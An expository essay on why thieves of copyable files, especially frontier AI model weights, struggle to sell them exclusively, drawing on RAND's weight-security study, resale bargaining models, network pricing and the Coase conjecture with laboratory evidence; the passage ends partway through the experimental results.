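# Why a Stolen File That Can Be Copied Is Hard to Sell Exclusively

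## What is being sold, and what an exclusive sale would require

In an exclusive sale, the seller promises the buyer that nobody else will get the item. Thieves sometimes make this promise when selling stolen computer files, such as customer databases, source code, and unreleased films. Unlike someone who sells a stolen necklace, a seller who hands over a copy of a file still has the file. The buyer can also make more copies, and neither can prove to the other that he won't pass the file on. A buyer who doubts the seller's promise has little reason to pay for exclusivity.

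This is an old problem in the economics of information. It matters more now because the weights of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) are files that cost enormous sums to make and that a thief could carry off on a single drive.

### Model weights and the cost of a copy

A large language model is a long calculation. Software turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The numbers in the tables start out random, and training on a vast body of text gradually adjusts them until the predictions become good. The finished numbers are the model's weights. The developer saves them to disk, usually as a set of files that people in the industry keep together and speak of as one.

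In a study of how to protect these files, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would want them more than anything else the developer owns. To rebuild a model from scratch, a rival needs the training data, the algorithms and a huge amount of computing (RAND cites an estimate of thousands of processor-years for OpenAI's GPT-4). Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, and enough computing power to run the model. He may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent "almost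 half of my time" thinking about protecting "that one file".

The cost of making the file depends on whether one counts only training or also the research behind it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of the equivalent spending. Budgets have grown since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter,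 though that figure covers the whole company rather than any one model.

The gap between the cost of the research and the cost of the final training run makes a stolen file worth more to some buyers than to others. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A buyer who already knows how to train the model therefore saves little more than the cost of the final run by acquiring the weights, while a buyer who doesn't also saves the cost of the research, if he could have done it at all.

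Copying a model's weights takes little time or equipment. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per parameter. It fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

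The file's size gives the developer some protection, because RAND expects it to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But this helps only when the file is being copied out of the developer's own network. Once the thief has it, he can copy it between his own drives without anyone monitoring him. Running the model is harder than copying it, because it takes expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model hub lists a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine.

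### A stolen painting and a stolen file

Suppose a thief sells a stolen painting to a collector. Once the collector has it, the thief can't sell it to anyone else, and the collector can confirm this by checking that the painting is still in his house. If he later sells it, he no longer has it. Only one person can hold the painting at a time, so the sale is exclusive without anyone having to promise not to sell it again.

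Now suppose the thief has a file. He sells a copy to one buyer on Monday and to another on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the Monday buyer sells a copy to a friend. Four people now have the file, and nobody lost their copy by selling one. The victim still has it too, because copying a file doesn't remove the original. So even an honest exclusive sale of stolen weights gives the buyer less than the collector gets. The developer would still have the model and may be renting out its use to the public the whole time, and the thief would still have it unless he really deleted his copy.

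Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2018) on the economics award contrasts ideas with machines and trained engineers: a machine at work in one factory can't work in another at the same time, while any number of firms can use an idea at once. Weights behave like ideas. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, seven providers were already offering it at the same time through OpenRouter, a service that routes customers to hosts of AI models, and most charged the same prices as Moonshot.

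Excludability, a seller's ability to keep people from using a good, is separate from non-rivalry. Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work that relied on this distinction. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, he describes non-rivalry as a claim about what production makes possible, whereas excludability depends on a choice about rules. Copying a film doesn't use it up, even where the law makes unauthorized copying a crime. Technical measures such as encryption can also exclude people as long as the key stays secret, but a buyer who wants to run the weights himself has to be able to read them.

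The holder of a non-rival good may still care who else has it. A company that buys a rival's secret loses part of its advantage if a third company buys it too, even though its own copy works as well as before. Economists call this a consumption externality, and it is the main reason anyone would pay extra to be the only customer.

### The two promises

An exclusive sale of a copyable file requires two promises that the sale of a stolen painting does not. The seller promises not to sell the file to anyone else, and the buyer promises not to sell copies of it.

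A buyer who wants sole possession needs more than the seller's promise not to sell the file again, because he usually can't be sure that he is the first customer or that he is dealing directly with the thief. If the thief sold a copy last month, that earlier customer could also resell it, and the new buyer has no agreement with him. If the file came through a middleman, the middleman is also an earlier buyer and may have kept a copy. Sole possession requires that the thief not sell the file again and that nobody else who ever bought it resell it, so a single further sale by any of them would end it.

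The buyer's promise not to resell matters to the seller financially, because every customer who can resell is a potential competitor. In the model in Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun's *Reselling Information* (2020), neither the seller nor the buyers can commit themselves not to sell to third parties later, so everyone expects competition and the price falls towards zero after the first sale. They say the result would change if the original seller held a permanent exclusive right to sell, like a copyright that never expires, or if each party could bind itself to sell only once.

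Many buyers need neither promise. A criminal group that wants to run a capable model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring can use its copy just as well if other groups have one. The same is largely true of a state laboratory that wants to study how a competitor built its model. Such buyers would pay for the file but should refuse to pay extra for exclusivity, or might prefer to wait for the price to drop. The promises matter to a buyer whose plans depend on others not having the file, such as a firm that hopes to sell a product built on the stolen model or a middleman who means to resell it. A buyer may also want few holders because each additional one might publish the file, or get caught and draw investigators to the rest.

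### How lawful sellers keep their promises

Sellers of software, films and data make promises like these every day, and customers pay for them. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that suitable legal measures make information something a person can own and sell. Without them, the owner can't simply sell it on the open market, because any one buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and destroy the owner's monopoly. Arrow thought the protection would always be partial, since using information reveals some of it and employees who change jobs take it with them.

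Copyright forbids copying by default, so a customer may do only what his licence allows. The licence can bar him from passing the file on, and often gives the seller a right to audit his use. A court can enforce both the copyright and the licence by awarding damages or ordering someone to stop.

The AI industry has recent examples of exclusivity created by contract. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that keeps the licence in force through 2032 but makes it non-exclusive. Two months earlier, OpenAI had given Amazon's cloud business exclusive third-party distribution of one of its products. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing that deal but took no legal action. Such a threat matters only because both sides know that a court would hear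 the case.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts how recipients may use the file. Anyone may download the weights, but Willison reports that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the weights commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Nothing technical stops a large hosting company from ignoring this clause, but Moonshot can sue it because it is identifiable and has assets.

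European law requires someone who resells downloaded software to give it up, as the seller of a painting does. In a 2012 case between Oracle and UsedSoft, which traded in second-hand software licences, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer who lawfully resells downloaded software must make their own copy unusable at the time of resale, and infringes copyright by continuing to use it. The Court recognised that it is hard to prove whether a customer has done this. Goodwin's *EU Court of Justice Rules First Sale Doctrine Applies to Software Downloads* (2012) notes that the Court therefore let suppliers use technical measures such as product keys. With a key, the supplier need not know whether the old copy still exists, as long as it no longer works.

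A thief lacks the means that a legitimate seller uses to guarantee exclusivity. He doesn't own the copyright, so he can't grant a licence. A court will not enforce a contract for stolen goods, and a buyer who sued over a repeat sale would have to admit what he bought. An audit requires a known party to open his records, but a thief's safety depends on staying anonymous. His anonymity also makes the threat of damages ineffective, because the buyer can't find him. Product keys work only if the supplier controls the software that checks them, and a bare file of weights contains no such check.

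Arrow notes that even without legal protection, someone who possesses information can keep a monopoly on it by using it himself. A thief could do something similar by running the stolen model on his own servers and charging for access, much as the developer does. He would keep control of the file, but he would have to pay for data-centre hardware and run a service that investigators could trace. As Arrow cautions, he also may not be able to exploit the information as effectively as others could. For most thieves it is simpler to sell copies, though exclusivity is then hard to promise.

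### Exploits, access and escrow

Other trades in copyable goods have a longer public record than the trade in stolen weights, and readers need to know some of their terms to understand that record.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit can be copied as easily as any other file, but when the maker learns of the flaw and repairs it, every copy loses much of its value at once. Each extra user makes discovery more likely, so buyers have a practical reason to care how many other buyers there are. Weights do not lose value in this way, although newer models overtake them.

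An exploit broker is a firm or person that buys exploits and resells them to governments or other clients. Some brokers are registered companies that use written contracts, so their dealings can appear in leaked files and court records.

An initial access broker is a criminal who breaks into networks and sells access to others, such as gangs that lock up a victim's data for ransom. That access may be just a working password. Passwords can be copied, but two gangs in the same network can interfere with each other or alert the victim, so access is less purely non-rival than a file of weights.

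In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers the goods. This settles who goes first, which is a serious problem between strangers who are both criminals. It doesn't protect the buyer if the seller sells the file again six months later, because by then the third party has paid the seller.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In their economic model, Ali and colleagues assume that every buyer values the information equally and that anyone who has it can sell it to anyone who lacks it. Their conclusions hold for markets of that kind, but a market may work differently if only a handful of buyers can use the information or if a buyer loses by sharing it.

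Contracts and price lists show what buyers paid for. A customer who pays more for a clause forbidding repeat sales evidently values it, but the clause doesn't show whether the seller obeyed it. Checking that requires court files or forensic work that finds the same goods in a second customer's hands, which takes luck as well as effort. Measurements of underground markets cover many more sales, but they mostly record what sellers advertised, and sellers have every reason to claim that a file is for one buyer only.

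Case reports cover only what became public, which biases them toward failed sales. If a thief sold a file to one buyer, deleted his own copy and kept quiet, a journalist or prosecutor would find almost no evidence. There would be much more to find if he broke his promise of exclusivity, or failed to find a buyer and published the file out of spite. The known cases can therefore show how exclusive sales go wrong, but not how often they succeed.

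## Bargaining models: what happens to the price once a buyer can resell

Ali and colleagues predict that the price falls after the first sale even if nobody breaks a promise. Buyers in their model don't care who else has the file and don't pay for sole possession, so the model is about the more basic question of what a seller can charge for a copy at all.

### One seller, several buyers and chance meetings

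One seller starts with the information, and several buyers want it. The information could be a fact, a skill or, closest to a stolen file, content that the seller can copy but can't protect with copyright. Each buyer values it at the same amount, v. From time to time, two people meet at random and can exchange money, the information, both or neither.

Two people trade only if they do better together by trading now than by walking away. The price then divides their joint gain in a fixed proportion, a rule economists call Nash bargaining. The seller's share is w, so w = 1/2 means an equal split. What someone gets by walking away depends on the deals he expects later, so one must solve the problem backwards from the last sale.

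Any given pair meets at a rate λ, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. The price depends on these rates only through the ratio λ/r. If people discount at 10% a year and a given pair meets ten times a year, the ratio is 100, and missing one meeting loses them very little. Most of the paper's results describe what happens as this ratio grows without limit.

### Two buyers and a file worth 1

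Take a thief and two buyers, Ann and Bob. The file is worth 1 to each buyer, and every pair splits its gains equally.

If neither buyer can resell, the thief is Ann's only source, and his dealings with Bob don't affect her. If she and the thief fail to agree today, they face the same choice at their next meeting, and the delay reduces each one's gain by the same proportion. They therefore split the value of her copy equally, and she pays 1/2. Bob also pays 1/2, so the thief earns 1 in total, half of what the two copies are worth to their buyers.

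If buyers can resell and Ann already has a copy, Bob can buy the same file from either her or the thief. When the thief meets Bob, the thief has a lot to lose by letting him leave without buying, because Ann may meet Bob next and make the sale. Bob has almost nothing to lose by leaving, since he will soon meet one of them again.

Ali and colleagues define γ = λ/(r+2λ) as the value today of a payment of 1 that the thief receives at Bob's next meeting with a supplier, but only if the thief is that supplier. At a price p, the thief gains p(1−γ) by selling now instead of waiting. Bob gains (1−p)(1−2γ) by buying now, because if he waits he can buy from either supplier. When meetings are frequent, γ is close to 1/2, so the thief's gain is about p/2 and Bob's is about zero. An equal split requires these gains to match, so p must also be close to zero.

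The cheap second copy then lowers the price of the first. Suppose nobody has bought yet and the thief offers Ann a copy at a price p. If she buys, she gains 1−p, plus almost nothing from reselling to Bob. If she waits and meetings are frequent, the thief is about equally likely to return to her first with the same offer or to sell to Bob first, in which case Ann then gets her copy almost free. Waiting is therefore worth about half of 1−p plus half of 1, or 1 − p/2, which is more than 1−p at any price above zero. Bob reasons the same way, so the thief can get almost nothing even for the first copy, although both buyers want the file and only he has it.

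Under the same rules, a thief would earn much more from a stolen painting than from the file, even though the file could serve both buyers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Ali and colleagues consider a good that exists in a single copy. Once Ann has it, Bob has missed his chance, so each buyer fears losing it to the other. This pushes the price towards 1, the good's whole value to the buyer.

### How much slow trading protects the price

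The price of the second copy is zero only in the limit. Solving the equation above gives a price of (1−2γ)/(2−3γ), or r/(2r+λ) in the slides' simpler notation. A holder can charge more when people meet more slowly or are more impatient.

The table applies that formula to three values of λ/r. The last column gives the price of the first copy when either buyer can wait to be second. Ali and colleagues report only the limit of this price, which is zero. At finite speeds, setting the thief's gain equal to the first buyer's gives a price of r(2r+3λ)/(2r+λ)². All the figures in the table are calculated from these two formulas and don't appear in the paper.

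| λ/r | Price of the second copy | Price of the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.029 |

With a discount rate of 10% a year, the top row describes a market where a given pair meets once in ten years. The first buyer there pays more than 1/2, the price without resale, because he expects to earn something by reselling. In the middle row the pair meets once a year, and the second copy costs only a twelfth of its value. If they met every week, the ratio would be 520 and the second copy would cost about 0.2% of its value.

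A file that goes out of date makes buyers less patient, which helps the seller. Suppose the file loses half its value every year, on top of the 10% discount. Together these act like a discount rate of about 79% a year, and with weekly meetings the second copy would cost about 1.5% of its current value, which is several times more than before but still very little. Ageing protects the price only where real chances to trade are also rare. They may well be rare among criminals, because a message from a stranger isn't a chance to trade until the buyer trusts him enough to pay. So λ in an underground market could be far lower than we would expect from the speed of the internet.

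It isn't obvious that competition should have such a strong effect here, because Bob never deals with both sellers at once and so can't play one off against the other on the spot. Ali and colleagues point to the Diamond paradox, an old result in economics in which small costs of finding another seller let every seller charge like a monopolist. They explain in their slides that the buyer needs only slight bargaining power to avoid this.

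At realistic speeds, the price depends heavily on how much bargaining power the buyer has. If the seller gets a share w of the gains, the second copy sells for wr/(r+(1−w)λ). When λ/r is 10, that price is 0.083 with an equal split but 0.45 if sellers take 90% of the gains. With the same 90% share, it falls to about 0.08 when λ/r is 100. A seller who could dictate terms, with w equal to 1, would get the full value however many rivals he had, but the model excludes that case. The price is therefore more likely to collapse when buyers are well connected and can bargain than when they are desperate and rarely find a seller.

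### Making one buyer go first

The thief can do better if he refuses to sell to Bob until Ann has bought. Ann can then no longer buy second, and waiting only brings her back to the same negotiation. She and the thief therefore bargain as if Bob didn't exist, splitting the value equally, so she pays 1/2. After that, she and the thief compete to supply Bob, who pays almost nothing.

Such a refusal only works if the thief wouldn't give in as soon as Bob offered him money. Suppose he meets Bob before Ann has bought. If they trade, they share a gain of about 1, the file's value to Bob, and the thief can expect almost nothing from Ann afterwards. If they don't trade, the thief can expect 1/2 from Ann, and Bob can expect a nearly free copy worth 1. Together they can expect 3/2 from waiting, which is more than they would get from trading now. No price would therefore make both prefer to trade now,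 so the thief can refuse even if he hasn't promised anyone that he would.

According to the slides, the refusal is credible only in a fairly fast market, where λ/r is above 5. In a slower market, Bob and the thief would lose too much by waiting, so they would trade when they met.

Ann pays half of what the file is worth to her, and Bob then gets it for almost nothing the next time he meets her or the seller. Ali and colleagues call Ann the "exclusive" first buyer, but she hasn't bought exclusivity, and she would much rather be in Bob's place. Either buyer could go first, since there is another equilibrium in which Bob pays and Ann waits. The arrangement works only if Ann, Bob and the seller all agree on which buyer pays first.

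Suppose instead that Ann wants sole possession and will never resell. The thief is then Bob's only possible supplier and can charge him 1/2, by the same reasoning as when buyers can't resell. In a market full of resellers, the thief would earn almost nothing from a second copy. By keeping her promise not to resell, Ann makes that copy valuable to him again, which gives him a reason to break his promise not to sell to anyone else.

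### More buyers don't mean more money

Resale hurts the seller more when there are many buyers. If none of the n buyers could resell, the seller would get wv from each, or n times wv in total. With resale, Ali and colleagues prove that the seller gets at most wv in total, about as much as from a single buyer. With ten buyers and an equal split, that is at most 0.5v instead of 5v. Even a seller who can take nearly all the gains from every deal gets no more than one buyer's full value.

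The bound applies to every Markovian equilibrium, meaning one in which people's behaviour depends only on who currently has the file and not on earlier payments.

The proof again works backwards. When only one buyer is left without a copy, everyone else can supply him, and competition drives the price towards zero. The harder case is earlier, when two people hold copies and one of them might keep the price up by refusing to sell to a particular buyer. If the buyer had to pay the other holder the full bargained price, he would be left with (1−w)v, and the holder who refused him would earn nothing. By trading, those two could share the whole v, so they trade and the high price disappears. Refusing to sell can therefore be profitable only while a single person has the file, so the seller can earn much from only one sale.

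Ali and colleagues note that their argument also holds when buyers value the information differently and when pairs of traders split their gains in different proportions. A thief in such a market would earn the most by selling first to the buyer who values the file most. Finding ten more similar buyers would add almost nothing to his income.

### Collecting the money before releasing the file

Ali and colleagues also found what they call the prepay equilibrium, in which the seller earns the full n times wv while resale remains possible. The bound does not apply to it because players' behaviour depends on who has already paid.

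The thief lets either Ann or Bob make an advance payment, but doesn't hand over the file in return. If Ann pays, she gains the right to be second, so the thief sells the file to Bob first. Bob has to pay 1/2 for it, and Ann can then get a copy from him or the thief for almost nothing.

That right is worth 1/2, the difference between paying Bob's price and paying nothing. Ann and Bob both want it, but only one can have it. If Ann hesitates, Bob may pay for it before she next meets the thief, and she will then have to buy the file first. The thief loses almost nothing by waiting, so he can charge nearly 1/2 in advance for the right and another 1/2 for the file. His total is nearly 1, about what he would earn if resale were impossible.

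With n buyers, the seller collects wv from each of n−1 buyers before releasing anything. He then sells the file to the last buyer, also for wv. The buyers who paid in advance get copies from him or from the last buyer at a price near zero.

The description changed between versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, the seller sold tokens with no value of their own, and the slides still explain the idea that way. The 2022 revision uses ordinary payments that everyone tracks. In its abstract, all buyers pay before the release, but in the version that Ali and colleagues published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in November 2024, "most buyers" do. The later wording is more accurate because the last buyer pays when he gets the file.

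The scheme depends on resale, so it doesn't need a ban on it. An advance payment is worth making only if the file will be cheap later, and it will be cheap only because its holders compete to sell it. The seller also doesn't have to promise not to release the file early, because if he sold a copy before collecting the advance payments, nobody would have a reason to make them any more. Selling the first copy to someone who has already paid wouldn't help him either, because that buyer would rather wait until the file is cheap.

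However, buyers need a lot of trust in the seller, because each advance payment is unconditional and the buyer gets nothing in return when he makes it. The model assumes that the information is real and that buyers know its value, but a buyer approached by an anonymous thief knows neither whether the file is real nor what it is worth. He may be paying for a file that is incomplete or that the seller never had.

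Even if the file is genuine, the seller's only reason to complete the deal is the payment he still expects from the last buyer. With ten buyers and an equal split, he has already collected 4.5v and is waiting for another 0.5v. In the model, he loses nothing by waiting. A real thief has to weigh that last payment against the risk of getting caught, and could reasonably decide to disappear with the 4.5v.

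Buyers also need to know how many others have paid. Ali and colleagues suggest making the payments visible on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They argue that the seller wouldn't gain by posing as a buyer and faking some payments, because every real buyer expects to pay the same wv anyway. But a record of payments can't show that the file exists or that its holder will release it. They also point out that a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that carries out payments automatically) couldn't prevent resale, because people can hand over copies where the program can't detect it.

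The seller also has to know how many buyers there are. A buyer the seller hasn't counted can keep quiet, pay nothing in advance, and get a cheap copy at the end, which every buyer would prefer to do. It is hard to see how a seller could count buyers in an underground market, where they hide anyway.

So a thief might use prepayment to earn more than wv from a group of buyers who trusted him, but he could not use it to sell the file exclusively, because every buyer ends up with a copy when the scheme works as intended.

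### When not everybody knows everybody

In Ali and colleagues' model, anyone can deal with anyone. Real traders have limited contacts, and sometimes a file can reach a buyer by only one route. Polanski's *A decentralized model of information pricing in networks* (2007) studies bargaining over information among people who can deal only with those they are linked to. It assumes that there is one initial seller, that buyers are equally keen, and that nobody minds waiting. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the price is zero wherever the links form a closed loop. A buyer on a loop can always wait for the file to arrive from the other direction.

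Manea (2021), in *Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks*, extended this to any number of initial sellers and to buyers with different values. He calls a link a bottleneck if the file can reach someone only through it, and redundant if the file would get there by another route. Sellers earn money from sales over bottleneck links. A buyer with two possible suppliers gets the file free, as long as any pair that meets has some chance of trading.

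Suppose the thief knows Ann but cannot reach Bob, and Bob knows only Ann. After she buys, Ann is Bob's only supplier and can charge him 1/2. The thief takes half of that resale income as well as half of her own value, so Ann pays 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the thief and Bob knew each other, Ann would pay at most 1/2, even if the thief made her buy first. Manea remarks that the seller would be better off if he could cut his link to the other buyer.

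A buyer will therefore pay for exclusivity even though nobody in the model is harmed when others have the file. Ann pays more because only she can supply Bob. The effect grows with more clients. By Manea's formula, a middleman with four clients who know neither the thief nor one another would pay 1/2 + 4 × 1/4, or 3/2. If the clients could also buy from the thief, the middleman would pay no more than 1/2, so being their only supplier triples the price he pays. He still profits, since he earns 2 by reselling and also gets his own use of the file.

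Sellers in Manea's model can't restrict resale by contract, and the example doesn't rely on the thief keeping a promise. The thief can't sell to the middleman's clients because he doesn't know who they are. If he found out, he would want to sell to them himself, and the extra payment would no longer make sense. A broker with a confidential client list is therefore in a better position to pay for exclusivity than one whose clients are easy to find.

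The best network for the thief is a star, in which every buyer knows him but none of the other buyers. He then collects wv from each. When value reaches him through middlemen, he receives less with each step because each middleman keeps part of it. With equal splits, he gets half the value of a buyer he deals with directly, a quarter of the value of a buyer two steps away, and an eighth at three steps.

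A seller can lose all his profit even if his buyers have few contacts with one another. In Manea's *Supplement to "Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion"* (2021), a seller earns nothing if he has at least two contacts and his buyers could all still reach one another, directly or through others, without him. In large networks where links form at random, this condition almost certainly holds once the average person has slightly more contacts than the natural logarithm of the number of people. For a thousand people the logarithm is about 7, but this is a rough guide because the result is exact only as networks grow without limit. Real networks tend to be worse for the seller than random ones, because two people who both know him often know each other too.

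Criminals may be an exception. Manea cites Ahern's (2017) study of networks of people who traded illegally on inside information. Tips sometimes passed through four or more links between relatives and friends, and the recipients rewarded their sources with gifts and jobs. Manea concludes that sellers in these sparse networks could collect significant profits. A thief who offers a file privately through a few trusted contacts is in a similar position. If he advertises on a busy forum, he reaches more buyers, but they can also find one another there.

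Secrecy also hurts the thief, because hiding his sales makes it harder to convince a buyer that she must buy first. The slides assume that everyone sees each sale, so Ann knows that Bob hasn't bought yet and that she has to go first. Manea also considered the case where the price two people agree on can't depend on earlier trades, as when they have no way of knowing about them. If the thief, Ann and Bob can all deal with one another, the arrangement that makes Ann pay is then no longer possible, and the only price left is zero. This result comes from a model in which nobody minds waiting, so it may overstate the damage.

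Manea lists other simplifications in his model: everyone knows the network and what the file is worth to each buyer, copies are perfect substitutes, and his solution favours trade, which makes competition extreme. The assumption about copies seems reasonable for stolen files, since a tenth-hand copy works as well as the thief's own. The assumption that everyone knows the network is much less plausible when people conceal their identities. If it fails, a buyer may pay for a copy he could have had for nothing from someone he didn't know was selling. Neither Manea nor Ali and colleagues include buyers who lose when others hold the file, though Polanski had already extended the bargaining approach to include them in *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information*.

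## Economic and cryptographic theory: repeat sales, rival buyers and proof of deletion

In the bargaining models, the price falls because buyers resell the file. Even if every buyer keeps the file to himself, the thief can still lower his price later, and buyers who expect this will refuse to pay much now.

### The seller as his own competitor

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, described this problem for goods that last. As VoxEU retells it, he imagined a monopolist who owned all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell only some of it, at a high price. But after that sale, he gains by selling more of the remaining land for less. Buyers who expect this won't pay the high price.

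Suppose many people want a thief's file, and half would pay up to 10 for a copy and half up to 4. If he could fix his price permanently, he would choose 10, which brings in an average of 5 per person, rather than 4, which brings in 4. But once the keen buyers have paid, he will drop the price to 4 to sell to the rest, because another copy costs him nothing. A keen buyer who waits for that cut gains 6. If the delay reduces the value of that gain by a tenth, to 5.4, she will pay at most 4.6 today. If it halves the value, she will pay up to 7. The faster the thief can cut his price, the closer today's price comes to 4.

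Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), in *The Leasing Monopolist*, call it a paradox that a monopolist loses his profit because his goods last. Economists know this as the Coase conjecture. In Coase's original version, the price falls to about the cost of supplying one more unit, which for a file is close to zero. *Digital Durable Goods Monopoly* (2025) similarly notes that a seller of digital goods can widen a customer's access without producing anything more.

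An exclusive sale is the extreme case of limited supply, since the thief promises to sell only one copy. If buyers believed him, he could charge the most that any of them would pay. Because he can't make the promise credible, he earns less, even when buyers don't mind who else has the file.

How a second round of offers affects the seller's earnings depends on who is more impatient. Güth, Kröger and Normann (2002), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Privately Known Impatience*, worked out a case with one buyer and two rounds. The seller knows only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If he could make only one offer, he would ask 1/2 and earn 1/4 on average. With two rounds, his average falls to 1/8 if he is very impatient and the buyer is very patient. It rises to 1/3 if the reverse is true, because he can start high and lower the price later. A thief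 who fears arrest, or whose file is going out of date, is probably closer to the 1/8 case.

The conjecture can also fail when there are only a few buyers. EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, summarises a 1989 model by Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski in which the seller asks the keenest buyer for her full value and doesn't lower the price until she buys, so she gains nothing by waiting. With one buyer willing to pay 10 and another willing to pay 4, the thief would collect 14. This exception matters because stolen weights may well have few serious buyers. However, the seller has to know what his buyers would pay. Cason and Sharma (2001), in *Durable Goods, Coasian Dynamics, and Uncertainty*, showed that with two buyers, even slight uncertainty about this restores Coase's result.

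### Coase's remedies, tried on a stolen file

Coase's main remedy was to rent the good out instead of selling it. As Wiley and colleagues explain, buyers leave the market after their purchase, which tempts the seller to lower his price for those who remain. Renters still need the good the next month, so if the owner lowered the rent, he would also earn less from his best customers.

Someone who rents a file and hands it back may have kept a copy, so the thief can rent out a stolen model only by keeping the file and selling access to it, which brings hardware costs and exposure. Renting to a single known customer is harder still. *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) draws on a 1988 model by Hart and Tirole in which a customer who accepts a high rent reveals that he can afford it, and the owner then keeps charging it. A patient customer therefore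 refuses high rents for as long as he can.

A seller can also limit supply by contract. Coase's landowner could agree not to sell the rest of his land, and a court would enforce the contract. An artist who has made fifty prints from a copper plate can limit supply without a court by scoring the plate, so buyers can see that it will never make another clean print. A thief can do neither, because no court will enforce his contract and he can't show anyone that he has kept no copy.

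Some sellers promise to refund the difference if they later charge anyone less. Orbach's *The Durapolist Puzzle* gives the example of General Electric, which published a price book for its turbine generators in 1963 and stopped giving discounts. If it later discounted a product after all, it owed the same discount to everyone who had bought that product in the previous six months. General Electric paid an accounting firm to audit its prices, and Westinghouse copied the plan. Both plans lasted almost fifteen years, until antitrust charges forced the companies to drop them. A thief could offer the same refund, but his customer couldn't audit his sales or make him pay.

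Coase's buy-back promise fails for a different reason: every buyer could return a copy of the file, collect the money and go on using it. Coase proposed that the seller offer to repurchase the good at any time for just under the original price. Selling more would then push the market price down, and earlier buyers would return their units at the seller's expense. Orbach doubts that this works well even for ordinary goods, because returns are a nuisance for customers and leave the seller with used stock.

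Coase also suggested making the good less durable. A light bulb that lasts one year gives its maker less time to flood the market than one that lasts ten, and Coase argued that increasing supply quickly also costs more. A thief can't make weights wear out, though newer models will eventually make them less useful. Even if a file stays useful for only six months, he has plenty of time to sell it repeatedly, because he can make a copy in hours and the hundredth costs no more than the second.

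That leaves the seller's reputation. Orbach cites work by Ausubel and Deneckere showing that a seller who can build a reputation may be able to keep his price up. A thief has reason to protect his name if he expects future income from stealing and selling many more files, but little reason if he has a single file worth far more than anything he will sell again.

### What happened in laboratory markets

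Economists have tested Coase's prediction by paying students to act as buyers and sellers. Cason and Sharma had one seller face two buyers, who valued the good at 54 and 18 pesos. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Durable Good Monopoly*, the game continued to another round after each refusal with a probability of 60%, 75% or 90%, depending on the session. Everyone knew the two values in some sessions, while in others each value had a 5% chance of being the other one, which created a little uncertainty.

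Cason and Sharma found that median opening prices were far below the monopoly price and roughly what Coase's reasoning predicted, with or without the uncertainty. The 1989 model had predicted that sellers who knew the values would open close to 54. Buyers also held out longer than the theory predicted.

Reynolds reached a less favourable result in *Durable-goods monopoly* (2000). He matched a seller with one buyer or with five, and compared markets with one, two and six rounds. Opening prices rose with the number of rounds, though they should have fallen because more rounds give buyers more reason to wait. Prices did fall over the rounds, and buyers did refuse profitable offers, but sellers seem to have treated extra rounds as extra chances to ask for more. Reynolds concluded that probably no experiment would ever confirm the conjecture.

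Cason and Reynolds (2005), in *Bounded rationality in laboratory bargaining with asymmetric information*, then tested the theory in a game simple enough to give it the best chance of holding. The 131 participants bargained in pairs for one or two rounds. The buyer's value was 54 with 40% probability and 18 otherwise, and only the buyer knew which. The seller chose a price from 5 to 50, in steps of 5.

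In a second and last round, the seller can ask 15, which either kind of buyer will accept. A buyer with a value of 54 would then gain 39. If the chance of a second round is δ, she should accept an opening price p only if 54 − p is at least 39δ. With δ at 0.3, her limit is 42.3, so the seller should ask 40. With δ at 0.6, her limit is 30.6, so he should ask 30. With δ at 0.9, her limit is so low that the seller does better by asking 50 and almost always repeating that price in the second round.

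| Chance of a second round | Predicted opening price | Average opening price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 33.1 |
| 30% | 40 | 22.7 in Arizona, 30.6 at Purdue |
| 60% | 30 | 27.7 |
| 90% | 50 | 28.8 |

Except in the Arizona sessions, sellers opened at around 30 regardless of the chance of a second round. Nearly half of the sellers asked for 30 or less even when there was no chance of a second round and buyers had nothing to wait for.

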